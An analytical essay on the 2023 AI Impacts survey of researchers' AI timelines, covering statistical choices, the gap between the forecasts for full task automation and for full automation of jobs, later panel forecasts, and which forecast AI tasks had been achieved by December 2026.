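The mean and the median differ most when opinion is lopsided. For the early years of the forecast, most respondents give HLMI a low probability, but a minority give it a high one, which raises the mean above the median. For later years, most respondents think HLMI will probably have arrived, but a sceptical minority pulls down the mean, so the median overtakes it. Adamczewski found this pattern for HLMI, FAOL and all four occupations. For FAOL in 2080 and 2100, he found one large cluster of probabilities near zero and another near 100%, so the median can depend on which cluster is slightly bigger.

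The median can hide the views of a large minority. In an extreme case where 49% of experts were certain that HLMI would arrive by 2030 and 51% were certain that it wouldn't, the median probability would be 0%. The mean would be 49%, which seems a much better summary for anyone deciding whether to prepare. Adamczewski chose the median mainly because it gives the same result in both directions, and he rated his confidence that it improves on the mean as "very low".

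### Tasks and occupations in one forecast

Adamczewski also combined the answers about HLMI and FAOL, giving them equal weight. He thought automating all tasks and automating all occupations were close enough to treat as two wordings of one question, just as the fixed-years and fixed-probabilities forms are. He also worried that publishing two dates lets readers pick the one they like. He had "moderate" confidence in this change.

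His comparison gives the years in which each forecast reaches 20%, 50% and 80%. He got the FAOL date of 2110 by running the original method himself; the published date is 2116.

| Forecast | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, original method | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, original method | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| HLMI and FAOL combined, median of flexible curves | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

The 26-year difference between 2047 and 2073 comes mostly from adding the FAOL answers, not from better statistics. When Adamczewski applied his preferred methods to HLMI alone, the 50% date was very similar to the published one. Whether to add the FAOL answers depends on what one thinks the two questions mean. *Experts' AI timelines are longer than you have been told*, a forum post that quotes the report at length, takes its title from roughly the idea that better statistics moved the date. Using the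 median contributes more to the narrower range, and helps explain why the combined forecast reaches 80% slightly before the HLMI forecast does, even though half its weight comes from the much later FAOL answers.

The change in which Adamczewski had "very high" confidence doesn't affect any of these dates. The published charts show a narrow shaded band around the average curve, labelled as a 95% confidence interval. The researchers drew it by repeatedly resampling the respondents and recalculating the average, so the band shows how precisely they know the average. A band that contained 95% of the individual curves would fill almost the whole chart.

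Adamczewski's chart instead shows the middle half of respondents. Their probabilities that all tasks or occupations would be automated ranged from 1% to 60% for 2048 and from 25% to 100% for 2103. Some of this spread comes from the wording of the questions, since the chart pools people who saw different versions.

He recommends against quoting a single year. For readers who want one short sentence, he suggests giving 2048 to 2103 as the period when experts most expect full automation to become possible. The journal version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, published ten months later, kept the original method and dates.

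### What 2047 refers to

The average curve reaches 50% in 2047, but that year was not the typical respondent's answer. The median respondent gave a 50% chance within 20 years (by 2043) in the fixed-probabilities group and within 40 years (by 2063) in the fixed-years group.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, calls the 2047 figure a "median estimate". This common description is defensible if "median" means the year when the averaged forecast reaches 50%, but many readers will take it to mean the middle researcher's answer. The numerical error is small, since Adamczewski's median of the HLMI curves gives nearly the same year. It is a more serious mistake to think that researchers cluster around 2047, when the averaged forecast gives HLMI a 20% chance of arriving by 2031 and a 20% chance of still not having arrived in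 2110.

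## How much did expectations change, and was the change real?

AI researchers surveyed in the summer of 2022 gave high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) a 50% chance of arriving by 2060. Those surveyed in October 2023 gave it the same chance by 2047, 13 years earlier. In the six years before the 2022 survey, the date had moved by one year. The table gives the forecasts from the three surveys, as Grace and colleagues report them. The 2016 count includes answers that they later removed as unusable.

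| Survey | 10% chance of HLMI by | 50% chance of HLMI by | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2025 | 2061 | 259 |
| 2022 | 2029 | 2060 | 461 |
| 2023 | 2027 | 2047 | 1,714 |

The 10% date changed much less. It moved four years later between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, then two years earlier in the 2023 survey. Respondents in 2023 therefore thought HLMI less likely to arrive by 2025 than respondents in 2016 had, even though they expected it much sooner overall.

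Opinion also changed less than the 13-year shift suggests, because the forecast curve is nearly flat around its midpoint. In the 2023 fixed-years group, the average probability given to HLMI rose by only about one percentage point per year between 20 and 40 years out. At that slope, a rise of about 13 points in the average probability is enough to move the 50% date by 13 years. That is still a large change for fourteen months, but it does not mean the whole field decided HLMI was 13 years closer.

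### Could chance or a different sample explain it?

Each survey questioned a new sample, so some of the difference could be due to chance. Grace and colleagues checked this with Yuen's test, which compares trimmed means, the averages left after dropping a fixed share of each sample's highest and lowest answers. The test suits these data because a few answers of "never" would dominate an ordinary average.

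They ran the test on the fixed-probabilities group's answers about a 50% chance of HLMI. The trimmed mean wait was 12.5 years shorter in 2023 than in 2022, with a 95% confidence interval of 7.6 to 17.4 years. A little over a year of that drop is the time that passed between the surveys, since someone who still expected HLMI in 2050 would have given a shorter wait in 2023. Subtracting this leaves about 11 years, and the bottom of the interval is still above six, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

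The test covers only half the sample. The other half got the fixed-years questions, and Adamczewski notes that these refer to different calendar years in each survey, so the raw answers can't be compared directly. But this half of the 2023 sample still expected HLMI sooner than the 2022 sample as a whole, even though the fixed-years form produces later dates. Their forecast reached a 50% chance of HLMI in 34 years, compared with 37 years in the 2022 forecast, which combined both forms.

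The two surveys also drew on different groups of researchers. In 2022 AI Impacts invited a random half of the people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, while in 2023 it invited everyone it could reach from those two conferences and four other venues. If people at the added venues had shorter timelines, the 50% date for HLMI would have moved earlier without anyone changing their mind. To check this, Grace and colleagues split the 2023 sample into those who had published at NeurIPS or ICML and those who hadn't. The two groups' dates differed by about a quarter of a year.

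Some differences remain that this check doesn't cover:

- **Completion.** Only 73% of respondents finished the survey in 2022, compared with 95% in 2023. The people who dropped out in 2022 may have had different views from those who stayed.
- **Answers of "never".** In 2022 the researchers replaced these with the largest number of years that anyone else had given, and in 2023 with 100 million years. The change could only have made the 2023 forecast later, so it can't explain the drop.
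- **Region.** People who had studied in Asia expected HLMI 11 years sooner than everyone else. That gap is smaller than the 13-year shift, so even replacing a sample with no Asian-educated researchers by one with nobody else would not quite account for it.

The publicity around ChatGPT may also have made people who expect rapid progress more likely to answer the 2023 survey. Nobody measured this. But such people would probably have been more worried about the outcome too, and the average probability respondents gave to an extremely bad outcome from HLMI fell from 14% to 9% between the two surveys. The 2023 sample therefore doesn't appear to have had a larger share of worried researchers.

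The change in opinion between 2022 and 2023 was very likely real, at least among the kind of researcher who answers these surveys. The contrast with 2016 to 2022, when expectations appeared to change little, is less certain. The 2016 sample was small, and even with far more answers, the interval for the 2022–2023 comparison extends about five years on either side of the estimate. The surveys could easily have missed a shift of several years between 2016 and 2022.

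### Why did the forecasts for concrete tasks move so little?

Researchers' predicted dates for the 32 tasks carried over from 2022 moved only slightly. Twenty-one tasks moved earlier and 11 moved later, and the average change was 1.0 year earlier. If researchers had really concluded that AI was advancing much faster, these dates would probably have moved more.

The contrast with HLMI is partly arithmetic. Respondents in 2023 expected most of the tasks within ten years, and a task nine years away can't move 13 years closer. It is fairer to compare the proportional fall in the wait. For HLMI, the wait fell from 37 years to 24, or by about a third. For the tasks, the date moved one year earlier while fourteen months passed, so the average wait fell by a little over two years. A one-third fall in a nine-year wait would be three years. On this rough comparison, the tasks did move less than HLMI,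 but the difference is much smaller than the raw shifts of one year and 13 years suggest.

Yuen's test gives a somewhat weaker result for the tasks. The difference in trimmed means averages about 1.6 years across the 32 tasks, not much more than the time between the surveys. Only seven of the 32 changes were statistically significant on their own, all towards shorter waits. The test could easily miss real changes because few people answered about each task. For proving publishable mathematical theorems, for example, the confidence interval for the change runs from a wait seven years longer to one seven years shorter.

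Five of the seven tasks, however, involve language: translating speech, transcribing it, writing a best-seller and answering two kinds of difficult factual question. Only about a dozen of the 32 tasks are mainly about language, so language tasks are overrepresented among the seven. This suggests that researchers were reacting to what ChatGPT and GPT-4 could do, and were not just caught up in a general excitement about AI.

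Forecasts moved later for 15 of the 18 tasks that Grace and colleagues compared with the 2016 survey, but this is poor evidence that researchers had become more pessimistic. The method makes a later date likely for any task that the 2016 respondents expected soon. Every fitted curve starts at zero in the year of the survey, so a 2023 forecast can't give a date before 2023. The team also kept the old tasks on the list whether or not it thought AI could already do them. If the 2016 forecast for a task was 2021, the 2023 forecast had to be later, even if AI had managed the task by then.

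That leaves two explanations for why forecasts for HLMI moved more than forecasts for individual tasks, and the survey can't separate them. Researchers may have learned something about generality. ChatGPT was a single system that could do passable work on thousands of tasks nobody had trained it for, which is a better reason to revise a forecast about every task than a forecast about one task, such as folding laundry. Alternatively, their answers may have followed their overall impression of the field, which had improved a great deal, because people have little evidence for dating something as remote as HLMI. I think both probably contributed. The second explanation fits with how much the answers shift when the wording changes, and it suggests that the direction of the change is more informative than its size.

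### Progress in the respondents' own fields

Grace and colleagues also estimated when human-level AI would arrive without asking anyone to predict a date. Respondents named the area of AI they had worked in longest, said how long they had worked in it, and estimated how much of the distance to human-level performance it had covered in that time. Grace and colleagues then assumed that progress would continue at the same rate. If a respondent estimated that an area had covered 20% of the distance in five years, the remaining 80% would take another 20 years.

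The median projection was 19 years, which is close to the 24 years that respondents gave for HLMI when asked directly. (The journal article describes dividing the years worked by the fraction covered, which would count from the start of the person's time in the area and not from 2023. If the team did exactly that, the remaining wait is a few years shorter than 19.)

The projection does not account for acceleration, and most respondents thought progress had accelerated. Sixty percent said their area had advanced faster in the second half of their time working in it, and 17% said the first half had been faster. If the acceleration continued, human-level performance would come sooner than projected.

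But it isn't clear what "human-level" means for many of these areas. An ability such as speech recognition can be compared with a person's, but some of the areas are methods, such as reinforcement learning (training a system by rewarding good results). HLMI might arrive through a few very successful methods while most others are far behind, or only once the slowest ability reaches human level. Grace and colleagues call the estimate "very rough". At most, it shows that the direct forecast of 24 years wasn't wildly out of line with what researchers saw in their own work.

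In 2016, 67% of researchers said progress had been faster in the second half of their time working in their area, compared with 56% in 2022 and 60% in 2023. The share rose slightly after ChatGPT's release, but it was highest in 2016, when the forecast date for HLMI was also the latest. The 13-year shift in the 2023 forecast therefore wasn't caused by a jump in the share of researchers who felt that their own area was speeding up.

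### Expert timelines since 2023

Other forecasts also moved to earlier dates after 2023. Grace and colleagues cite the forecasting website Metaculus, where the median date for the first general AI system moved from 2039 to 2031 between 2023 and 2025. Metaculus users choose to take part, and its definition differs from the survey's, so the dates themselves are not comparable.

AI Impacts' FAQ still listed the results of its 2024 survey as "coming soon" in October 2025. The results have since come out, but those answers are now two years old as well.

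The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives more recent forecasts for artificial general intelligence (AGI). They come from the institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly surveys experts (AI scientists, people in industry, policy researchers and economists), superforecasters (people with unusually good records at predicting events) and members of the public. In the survey run from April 20 to May 11, 2026, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047.

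It would be easy to read this as showing that experts had pushed their timelines back from 2047 to 2050. The two surveys asked about different things, though:

| | 2023 survey | LEAP, spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who answered | Authors from six AI venues | A selected panel from several professions |
| Work covered | Every task, including physical ones | Non-physical work only |
| Standard | Better than human workers | Better than the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of tasks in each occupation |
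| Cost | Cheaper than human workers | Up to five times the cost of human labor |
| What has to happen | The machines are feasible | A system is on sale and most of the panel agrees that it is AGI |
| Condition | Science continues without major disruption | The panel agrees before 2100 |

Leaving out physical work and allowing a higher cost should make LEAP's milestone arrive earlier than HLMI. Requiring a commercial product and a panel's agreement should make it arrive later, since experts could argue for years about whether a system qualifies. The median date of 2050 also assumes that the panel agrees by 2100. If the chance of that is 80%, the overall chance of agreement by 2050 is about 40%, and it doesn't reach 50% until the late 2050s. These figures are approximate because they combine medians from two separate questions.

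It is also easy to confuse predicting what a panel will say with predicting what AI will do. The Forecasting Research Institute revised its report on an earlier LEAP survey after readers pointed out a mistake of this kind.

LEAP is more useful for measuring change than the AI Impacts surveys because it questions the same people again, which shows whether individuals changed their opinions. The AI Impacts surveys question a new sample each time. In the summer of 2025, the institute first asked how important AI would be by 2040, on a scale where 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both then and in spring 2026, the average rose modestly, from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters.

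The same panel was too cautious about the near future. The institute asked how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, measured by the time a human expert would need. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours. On May 8, while the survey was still open and more than seven months before that deadline, the AI evaluation group METR published a result of 3.1 hours for Anthropic's Mythos model.

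Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found the same pattern more widely when he scored 18 months of predictions that October. AI experts did better than superforecasters but still underestimated the pace of progress. His results cover short-range forecasts, so they can't confirm a date in the 2040s, but they suggest that the 2023 respondents were right to move their forecasts earlier.

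## Why was the automation of every job expected so much later?

The combined forecast gave high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) a 50% chance by 2047 but didn't give full automation of labor (FAOL) the same chance until 2116. This order looks backwards because jobs are made up of tasks, so machines that did every task better and more cheaply than people should also be able to do every job. If anything, FAOL should come first, since some tasks belong to no occupation and the definition of FAOL requires only that suitable machines "could be built". Grace and colleagues call the gap surprising and say they don't know what accounts for it.

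All three surveys had a gap of more than sixty years.

| Survey | 50% chance of HLMI by | 50% chance of FAOL by | Gap | 10% chance of FAOL by | FAOL answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years | 2036 | 97 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years | 2050 | 202 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years | 2037 | 774 |

The FAOL date moved 26 years later between 2016 and 2022, then 48 years earlier in 2023. Some of that movement is probably noise because the first two surveys had so few answers, but the 2023 drop is unlikely to be noise alone. In the fixed-probabilities group, the trimmed mean wait for a 50% chance fell by 37.5 years, with a 95% confidence interval of 13 to 62 years.

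Between 2022 and 2023, the expected wait for HLMI fell from 37 years to 24, and the expected wait for FAOL fell from 142 years to 93. The gap between them shrank in years, but both waits fell by about 35%, so the wait for FAOL remained nearly four times as long as the wait for HLMI.

Most readers see only the earlier date, the one for HLMI. Adamczewski looked at the first 20 articles that Google Scholar listed as citing the January 2024 preprint. Seven gave a date for HLMI or FAOL, and six of those gave only the HLMI date, while one gave both. After the previous survey, AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) also reported the HLMI date alone, before anyone had analysed the FAOL answers. It warned that the date was probably low compared with an overall estimate.

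### What respondents said about FAOL

The gap also appears in the raw answers, so it doesn't come from the curve fitting. The table compares the FAOL answers, as Adamczewski reports them, with the median answers about HLMI.

| Question | FAOL, 15th percentile | FAOL, median | FAOL, 85th percentile | HLMI, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 10 | 40 | 100 | 5 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 | 200 | 20 |
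| Years until a 90% chance | 35 | 100 | 500 | 50 |
| Chance within 10 years | 0% | 0% | 10% | 10% |
| Chance within 20 years | 0% | 2% | 30% | 30% |
| Chance within 50 years (40 for HLMI) | 0% | 10% | 60% | 50% |

In the fixed-years group, the median respondent asked about FAOL gave it a 10% chance within 50 years, while the median respondent asked about HLMI gave it a 50% chance within 40 years. The FAOL and HLMI forecasts differed most about the near future. The median time to a 10% chance was eight times as long for FAOL as for HLMI, but the median time to a 90% chance was only twice as long.

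Few respondents thought full automation was impossible. An answer of "never" was counted as 100 million years, so the mean answer of 784,000 years for a 50% chance implies that only about three of nearly 400 people said "never".

Adamczewski found that opinions about FAOL in 2080 and 2100 formed two clusters, but he found no comparable split in the HLMI answers. Respondents could have understood the FAOL question differently, some treating it as much the same as HLMI and others as something far more remote. But his charts pool the two framings, and the fixed-years framing produces later dates, so part of the split may come from the framing.

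### Four jobs, then a last one

Respondents answered several other questions before the FAOL question. The AI Impacts (2022) questionnaire, which the 2023 survey largely repeated, listed truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher in one grid. Respondents then named an existing occupation they thought would be "among the final ones" to be automated, and estimated when machines could do it. After that, they estimated when every occupation would be automated.

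Grace and colleagues plotted the dates for the four jobs without printing the numbers, but their 2023 chart is in date order, and the preprint gives the waits for several neighbouring tasks. Truck driver falls between two tasks with 12-year waits, and surgeon comes after a task with a 27-year wait. According to the journal article, the dates for truck driver, surgeon and retail salesperson were later than in 2016, for which Grace and colleagues did publish years. These clues give the approximate dates below. The last column shows how the trimmed mean wait for a 50% chance changed in the fixed-probabilities group.

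| Occupation | 50% chance by (2016 survey) | 50% chance by (2023 survey) | Change in wait, 2022 to 2023 | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail salesperson | 2031 | Between 2031 and 2035 | 3.5 years shorter | 1.0 to 5.9 years shorter |
| Truck driver | 2027 | About 2035 | 0.1 years longer | 2.7 years longer to 2.4 years shorter |
| Surgeon | 2053 | After 2053 | 5.9 years shorter | 0.3 to 11.6 years shorter |
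| AI researcher | Later than in 2023 | After surgeon, before 2116 | 21.8 years shorter | 8.6 to 35.1 years shorter |

A little over a year of each reduction is just the time that passed between the surveys. The intervals for retail salespeople and surgeons start at 1.0 and 0.3 years, so the evidence that opinion changed is weaker for those jobs than the table suggests. For AI researchers, AI Impacts puts the reduction in the combined forecast at a quarter of a century, which is far too large for this to matter.

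These are probabilities that machines could do a whole job. HolonIQ's *How likely are different occupations to be fully automated* (2023) charts answers from the 2022 survey, which were about 90% for truck drivers within 50 years, 80% for retail salespeople and roughly half for surgeons. The accompanying note misreads these as the amount of each job that machines will take over, including half of all surgery. A 50% chance that surgeons become fully automatable could be right whether machines do nearly all operations by then or hardly any.

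The researchers used the categories of O*NET, a US database of occupations, to sort the jobs that respondents named as among the last to be automated. The most common category was "Computer and Mathematical" with 91 answers, followed by the sciences (77), healthcare practitioners and technical staff (56), management (49), and arts, design, entertainment, sports and media (39).

AI researchers often chose computing and mathematics, perhaps because they know the hard parts of that work better than those of plumbing or nursing, or because they are reluctant to think of themselves as replaceable. The questionnaire may also have prompted this answer, since they had just filled in a grid that included "AI researcher".

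### Would people have expected science to be disrupted?

Respondents were told to assume that science would continue "without major negative disruption" only in the HLMI question. Those who thought a war or some other disaster was likely to halt research should therefore have given later dates for FAOL.

The assumption about science is a poor explanation for most of the gap. On average, respondents gave HLMI an 18.3% chance within ten years and FAOL a 6.0% chance. If the two milestones were really the same and only the assumption about science separated them, the chance of FAOL would be at least 18.3% multiplied by the chance that science avoids major disruption. For the result to be as low as 6.0%, respondents would have to believe there was about a two-in-three chance of a major disruption to science within a decade.

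Respondents' answers about particular jobs suggest that they didn't expect research to collapse. Those questions also didn't tell them to assume that scientific activity would continue without major disruption, yet the median respondent in the fixed-years group gave a 90% chance that the job of retail salesperson would be fully automatable by 2073.

### Did thinking about real jobs change the answers?

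Grace and colleagues also suggest that working through specific occupations may have shifted respondents' expectations. People can easily agree that machines will do "every task" without picturing the difficult ones. A respondent who has just named a very difficult job and dated its automation to 2100 can't consistently give an earlier date for the automation of all jobs.

The answers about the last job changed much as this predicts. Between 2022 and 2023, the trimmed mean wait for it fell by 31.7 years, close to the 37.5-year fall for FAOL and far more than the 12.5-year fall for HLMI. But the interval for the 31.7-year fall runs from 4.5 to 59 years, so the match with FAOL could be a coincidence.

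Naming a last job can't be the whole cause, because the gap already appeared in the grid, which respondents filled in before they had thought about which job would go last. Its forecasts for surgeon and AI researcher are both later than 2047, the forecast for HLMI, although HLMI would require machines to be better at everything that surgeons and AI researchers do.

Simply seeing a concrete job might have been enough to make respondents give later dates. If so, the FAOL answers may be more careful, since they came from people who had considered some of the hard cases. They aren't necessarily more accurate, though, because it is easier to think of obstacles than of ways researchers might get round them, particularly over several decades.

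### Does "occupation" suggest something different from "task"?

The preprint mentions two more possible explanations, which the journal version leaves out. Both came up when the team tested its questions. People may think of occupations, but not tasks, as including physical work. They may also take "full automation of labor" to mean that employers have actually replaced their workers, although the question included the instruction to "think feasibility, not adoption".

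Physical work doesn't explain the pattern of answers very well. Driving a truck and working in a shop are both partly physical, and respondents expected machines to be capable of them by about 2035. AI research is mostly done at a desk, and they put it last of the four occupations. Three of the five most common categories of job named as last to be automated (computing, management and science) are also largely desk work, apart from some laboratory and field science. Respondents might still have ignored physical tasks when they dated HLMI, which would make 2047 too early a forecast for "every task". But that wouldn't explain why their date for AI researchers is also later than 2047.

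The evidence on adoption is more mixed. Respondents ruled out early dates for FAOL in particular, as they would have if they had added time for employers, regulators and customers to accept the machines. The median waits for FAOL are 35, 50 and 50 years longer than those for HLMI at the three probability levels, which looks a lot like a fixed delay.

On the other hand, adoption should be a bigger obstacle for surgeons than for AI researchers. Hospitals need regulators' approval and patients' consent, while an AI company could start using an automated researcher as soon as it worked. Yet respondents expected surgeons to become automatable first. A fixed delay also fits badly with the gap between the two milestones shrinking by 35 years from 2022 to 2023. ChatGPT's rapid spread may have persuaded some researchers that adoption would be fast, but 35 years is a large drop for a fourteen-month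 period.

A more important difference may be how easily respondents could follow an instruction in both questions, which was to ignore work for which being human is "intrinsically advantageous", such as serving on a jury. This is fairly easy for a single task, but for a whole occupation such as priest, athlete or head of state, it is hard to say what remains without the human part. A respondent who included such jobs would give a very late date, while one who excluded them might give nearly the same date as for HLMI. This could help explain the two clusters of opinion about 2080 and 2100.

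"Task" may also suggest something small and self-contained. Respondents gave AI a 50% chance of being able to research and write a good machine learning paper by 2042, more than a decade before the date for automating the job of AI researcher. The standards differ, since only the job had to be done more cheaply than by people. Still, many respondents probably thought that an AI researcher does more than produce papers. Choosing a problem, noticing that an experiment has gone wrong and supervising students are all tasks under the definition of HLMI, but people may not think of them when they read the word "task".

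The most plausible explanation is that the HLMI question led respondents to picture separate tasks, while the FAOL questions led them to picture whole jobs, including the parts that are hardest to specify, and that some also added time for adoption. The survey can't show how much each factor contributed to the gap, because the two sets of questions differed in several ways.

### An experiment that could separate the causes

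A future survey could test those differences separately. It could randomly include or omit the assumption about science, put the questions on particular jobs before or after the main question, and ask about "every task" or "every occupation". Combining those choices would make eight versions, and the 2,488 usable answers about HLMI and FAOL in the 2023 survey would have been enough for about 310 people per version. If moving the four jobs to the end made the FAOL forecast decades earlier, the order of the questions would be a major cause of the gap.

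To learn how respondents interpreted the questions, a future survey could ask them, after they give a date, whether they had included physical work, whether they had allowed time for adoption, and which jobs they had left out because being human is an advantage in them. It could also ask the same people about both HLMI and FAOL. In 2023 nobody was asked about both, so nobody had to reconcile an HLMI date in the 2040s with an FAOL date in the next century. Some respondents would probably notice the conflict and change one of their answers, and it would be useful to know which one.

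Until someone runs such an experiment, neither date should be treated as the researchers' real forecast. Adamczewski combines the two into a date in between, but that doesn't show which question people understood as intended.

### The four jobs since 2023

The distinction between feasibility and adoption also matters when judging the job forecasts, as truck driving shows. In spring 2025, Aurora began hauling freight between Dallas and Houston with nobody at the wheel. Within weeks it put an observer back in the driver's seat at the truck manufacturer's request, while maintaining that the system didn't need one. This slowed adoption but didn't make the software drive any worse. Even without an observer, driving one highway route falls well short of the survey's standard, which requires doing the whole job, including driving in bad weather and on city streets, at a lower cost than a human driver.

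Surgery had further to go. In July 2025 a team led from Johns Hopkins University reported that a robot had carried out a central part of gallbladder removal, clipping and cutting the ducts and arteries, on eight pig organs without a surgeon controlling it. The robot was slower than a surgeon, and the organs were not in living animals. Hospitals have used robots steered by surgeons for many years, but these don't count towards the forecast because the survey asked about unaided machines.

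Retail is the hardest of the four occupations to judge from the outside. Online shops and self-checkouts have reduced the need for sales staff, but partly by having customers do the work themselves. A shop can therefore manage without salespeople even if no machine can do a salesperson's job.

The forecast for AI researchers looks the most likely to be too late. The work needs little physical skill, and AI companies have strong reasons to automate it and need few outside permissions. Respondents had already moved the date about 25 years earlier in a single year, and short-range forecasts made since then have mostly underestimated progress. The three-hour software tasks that METR measured in May 2026 are still much shorter than a research project, which can take months. But a date after 2053 leaves more than 25 years to close that gap, and if AI closes it early, automated researchers could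 help automate the other jobs sooner.

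## Which of the 39 task forecasts have come true?

AI has done several of the 39 tasks years earlier than the survey forecast, most clearly in programming, computer security and mathematics. Robots still fall short on most of the manual tasks, but the forecast dates for those haven't arrived yet. For many other tasks, whether AI has succeeded depends on a single clause in the task's description, such as "without more input from humans".

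### The forecasts

Each task's forecast date is the year in which the respondents' average curve reaches a 50% chance that the task is feasible for a leading lab.

All but six of the tasks had dates within ten years, or by 2033. (The preprint says "all but four" but then lists six, and the journal version says six.) Grace and colleagues give the waits for the slower six:

| Task | Years until a 50% chance | Date |
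|---|---|---|
| Work out the equations governing a virtual world by spending time in it | 12 | 2035 |
| Replicate a published machine learning study | 12 | 2035 |
| Install the electrical wiring in a new home | 17 | 2040 |
| Carry out a machine learning study and write a paper good enough for a leading conference | 19 | 2042 |
| Routinely find and prove theorems that top mathematics journals would publish | 22 | 2045 |
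| Solve a long-standing unsolved problem in mathematics | 27 | 2050 |

The forecast date for solving the unsolved math problem is three years later than the date for HLMI, which would do every task better than people. Both dates could be right, because human mathematicians had failed at these problems for decades, and a machine could be better than them and still fail. But respondents are unlikely to have expected that machines better than every mathematician would need much longer to solve one problem from a list.

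By 2023, researchers already expected some hard tasks to take much less time than they had in 2016. Grace (2017) reports that four tasks in the 2016 survey were expected to take more than ten years under both framings of the question: translating a new language from a single bilingual text, proving publishable theorems, doing well in the Putnam mathematics contest, and writing a *New York Times* best-seller. In the 2023 survey, only proving theorems was still expected to take more than ten years.

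Neither version of the paper prints a date for every task. AI Impacts gives a date of about 2030 for writing a best-seller, and dates within five years of the survey for building a payment website, imitating a pop star and fine-tuning a language model. The journal's chart lists the tasks in date order, which narrows down the other dates. Folding laundry, for example, falls between fine-tuning and the best-seller, so its date is roughly 2028 to 2030.

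### Fifteen tasks in December 2026

In the table below, "met" means a public result satisfies the task description in substance. "Disputed" means a relevant result or ability exists but may not satisfy every part of the description. "Not met" means no well-known public result comes close, though a lab might be able to do the task if it tried.

| Task | 50% date | Status | What decides it |
|---|---|---|---|
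| Build a website that takes payments, from a specification | By 2028 | Met | Commercial coding agents do this |
| Fine-tune an open language model so that it improves on a benchmark | By 2028 | Met | Agents have done it unaided in tests |
| Find and patch a security flaw in widely used open-source software | 2030–2033 | Met | Autonomous systems did it in a US government contest in 2025 |
| Carry out a machine learning study and write the paper | 2042 | Disputed | A leading language conference accepted an AI-written paper, but people had helped to finish it |
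| Match the best entrants in the Putnam contest | 2030–2033 | Met | A DeepSeek model scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 exam |
| Routinely find and prove publishable theorems | 2045 | Disputed | The system must also choose the theorems |
| Solve a long-unsolved mathematical problem | 2050 | Disputed, probably met | "Without more input from humans" |
| Write fiction good enough for the *New York Times* best-seller list | About 2030 | Disputed | Sales depend on much besides the writing |
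| Compose a song good enough for the US Top 40 | 2028–2030 | Disputed | AI acts have topped smaller charts |
| Produce a song that passes for a particular artist's | By 2028 | Disputed | Experienced listeners must be unable to tell |
| Beat professional testers at all Atari games | 2028–2030 | Disputed | A 2020 system beat the human benchmark on all 57 games in the standard set |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a store employee | 2028–2030 | Not met | Speed |
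| Assemble any LEGO set from its instructions | 2030–2033 | Not met | "Any" set |
| Beat the fastest runners over 5 km of city streets | 2030–2033 | Met | A humanoid robot beat the human record over a longer distance |
| Wire a new house | 2040 | Not met | No comparable demonstration |

### Programming and research

AI can clearly build the payment website now. Companies such as Replit and Lovable sell agents that turn a written description into a working site with a database and card payments. The agent normally connects the site to a payment company's service, as a human developer would. Someone still has to open an account with that company, but the task was only to build the site.

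Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on selected examples. To meet the survey's description, the fine-tuned model only has to improve on a benchmark chosen beforehand. *PostTrainBench*, a test released in late 2025, gives a coding agent a small open model, one graphics processor and ten hours. The better agents raised the model's scores without help. Their versions did worse than those tuned by the model makers, but the survey didn't require matching them.

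Respondents expected AI to take much longer to find and patch a security flaw. In the chart, this is the last of the 33 tasks dated within ten years, but it took less than two. DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest for systems that find and repair flaws without human control. For the final, whose results came out in August 2025, the organisers planted flaws in open-source software. The seven finalists' systems found 54 of these and patched 43. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted and produced patches for 11.

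Writing a machine learning paper is harder to judge, because the standard is a paper "of a quality that could be accepted" at a leading conference. In 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI submitted three papers written by its AI Scientist system to a workshop at ICLR, one of the survey's six venues. One scored high enough for acceptance, and Sakana withdrew it as planned. But workshops accept a much larger share of papers than the main conference does. Later that year the main conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics, a leading venue for language research, accepted a paper from Zochi, a system from the start-up Intology. People had checked the results and tidied the figures and formatting.

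Strictly, that help breaks the rule against further human input. But it is unlikely to have made an unpublishable study publishable, and models have improved greatly since. "Could be accepted" is also a loose standard. When NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers in 2021, one committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. A lab that submitted many AI-written papers would get some accepted by luck. The task is probably feasible now, 16 years before the forecast date.

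Respondents expected replicating a paper to be easier than writing one, but early tests suggested it was still difficult. In April 2025 OpenAI published PaperBench, a benchmark in which AI agents try to reproduce 20 ICML papers. The best agent earned 21% of the available marks. That result is now old, and PaperBench's standard is stricter than the survey's, which came from the ML Reproducibility Challenge. Entrants in that challenge test a paper's central claims and don't have to reproduce every experiment.

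The remaining research task, finding the equations of a virtual world, may have been closer to being solved than respondents thought. In 2009 Michael Schmidt and Hod Lipson at Cornell University published a program that recovered laws of motion from recordings of swinging pendulums. The survey's task also requires the system to explore the world and run its own experiments. The survey gives rediscovering Newton's laws as an example, but any language model has now been trained on text that describes them, so a fair test would need a world with unfamiliar physics.

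### Mathematics

The Putnam is an annual exam for North American undergraduates, with 12 problems worth ten points each. The median score is often close to zero. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its DeepSeekMath-V2 model had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 exam, on which the best human score was 90. The problems had been public for nearly a year by then, so the model may have seen solutions. That concern applies much less to the next exam, in December 2025, when a system from the start-up Axiom solved eight of the new problems within the time allowed and the other four soon afterwards. A computer checked every proof.

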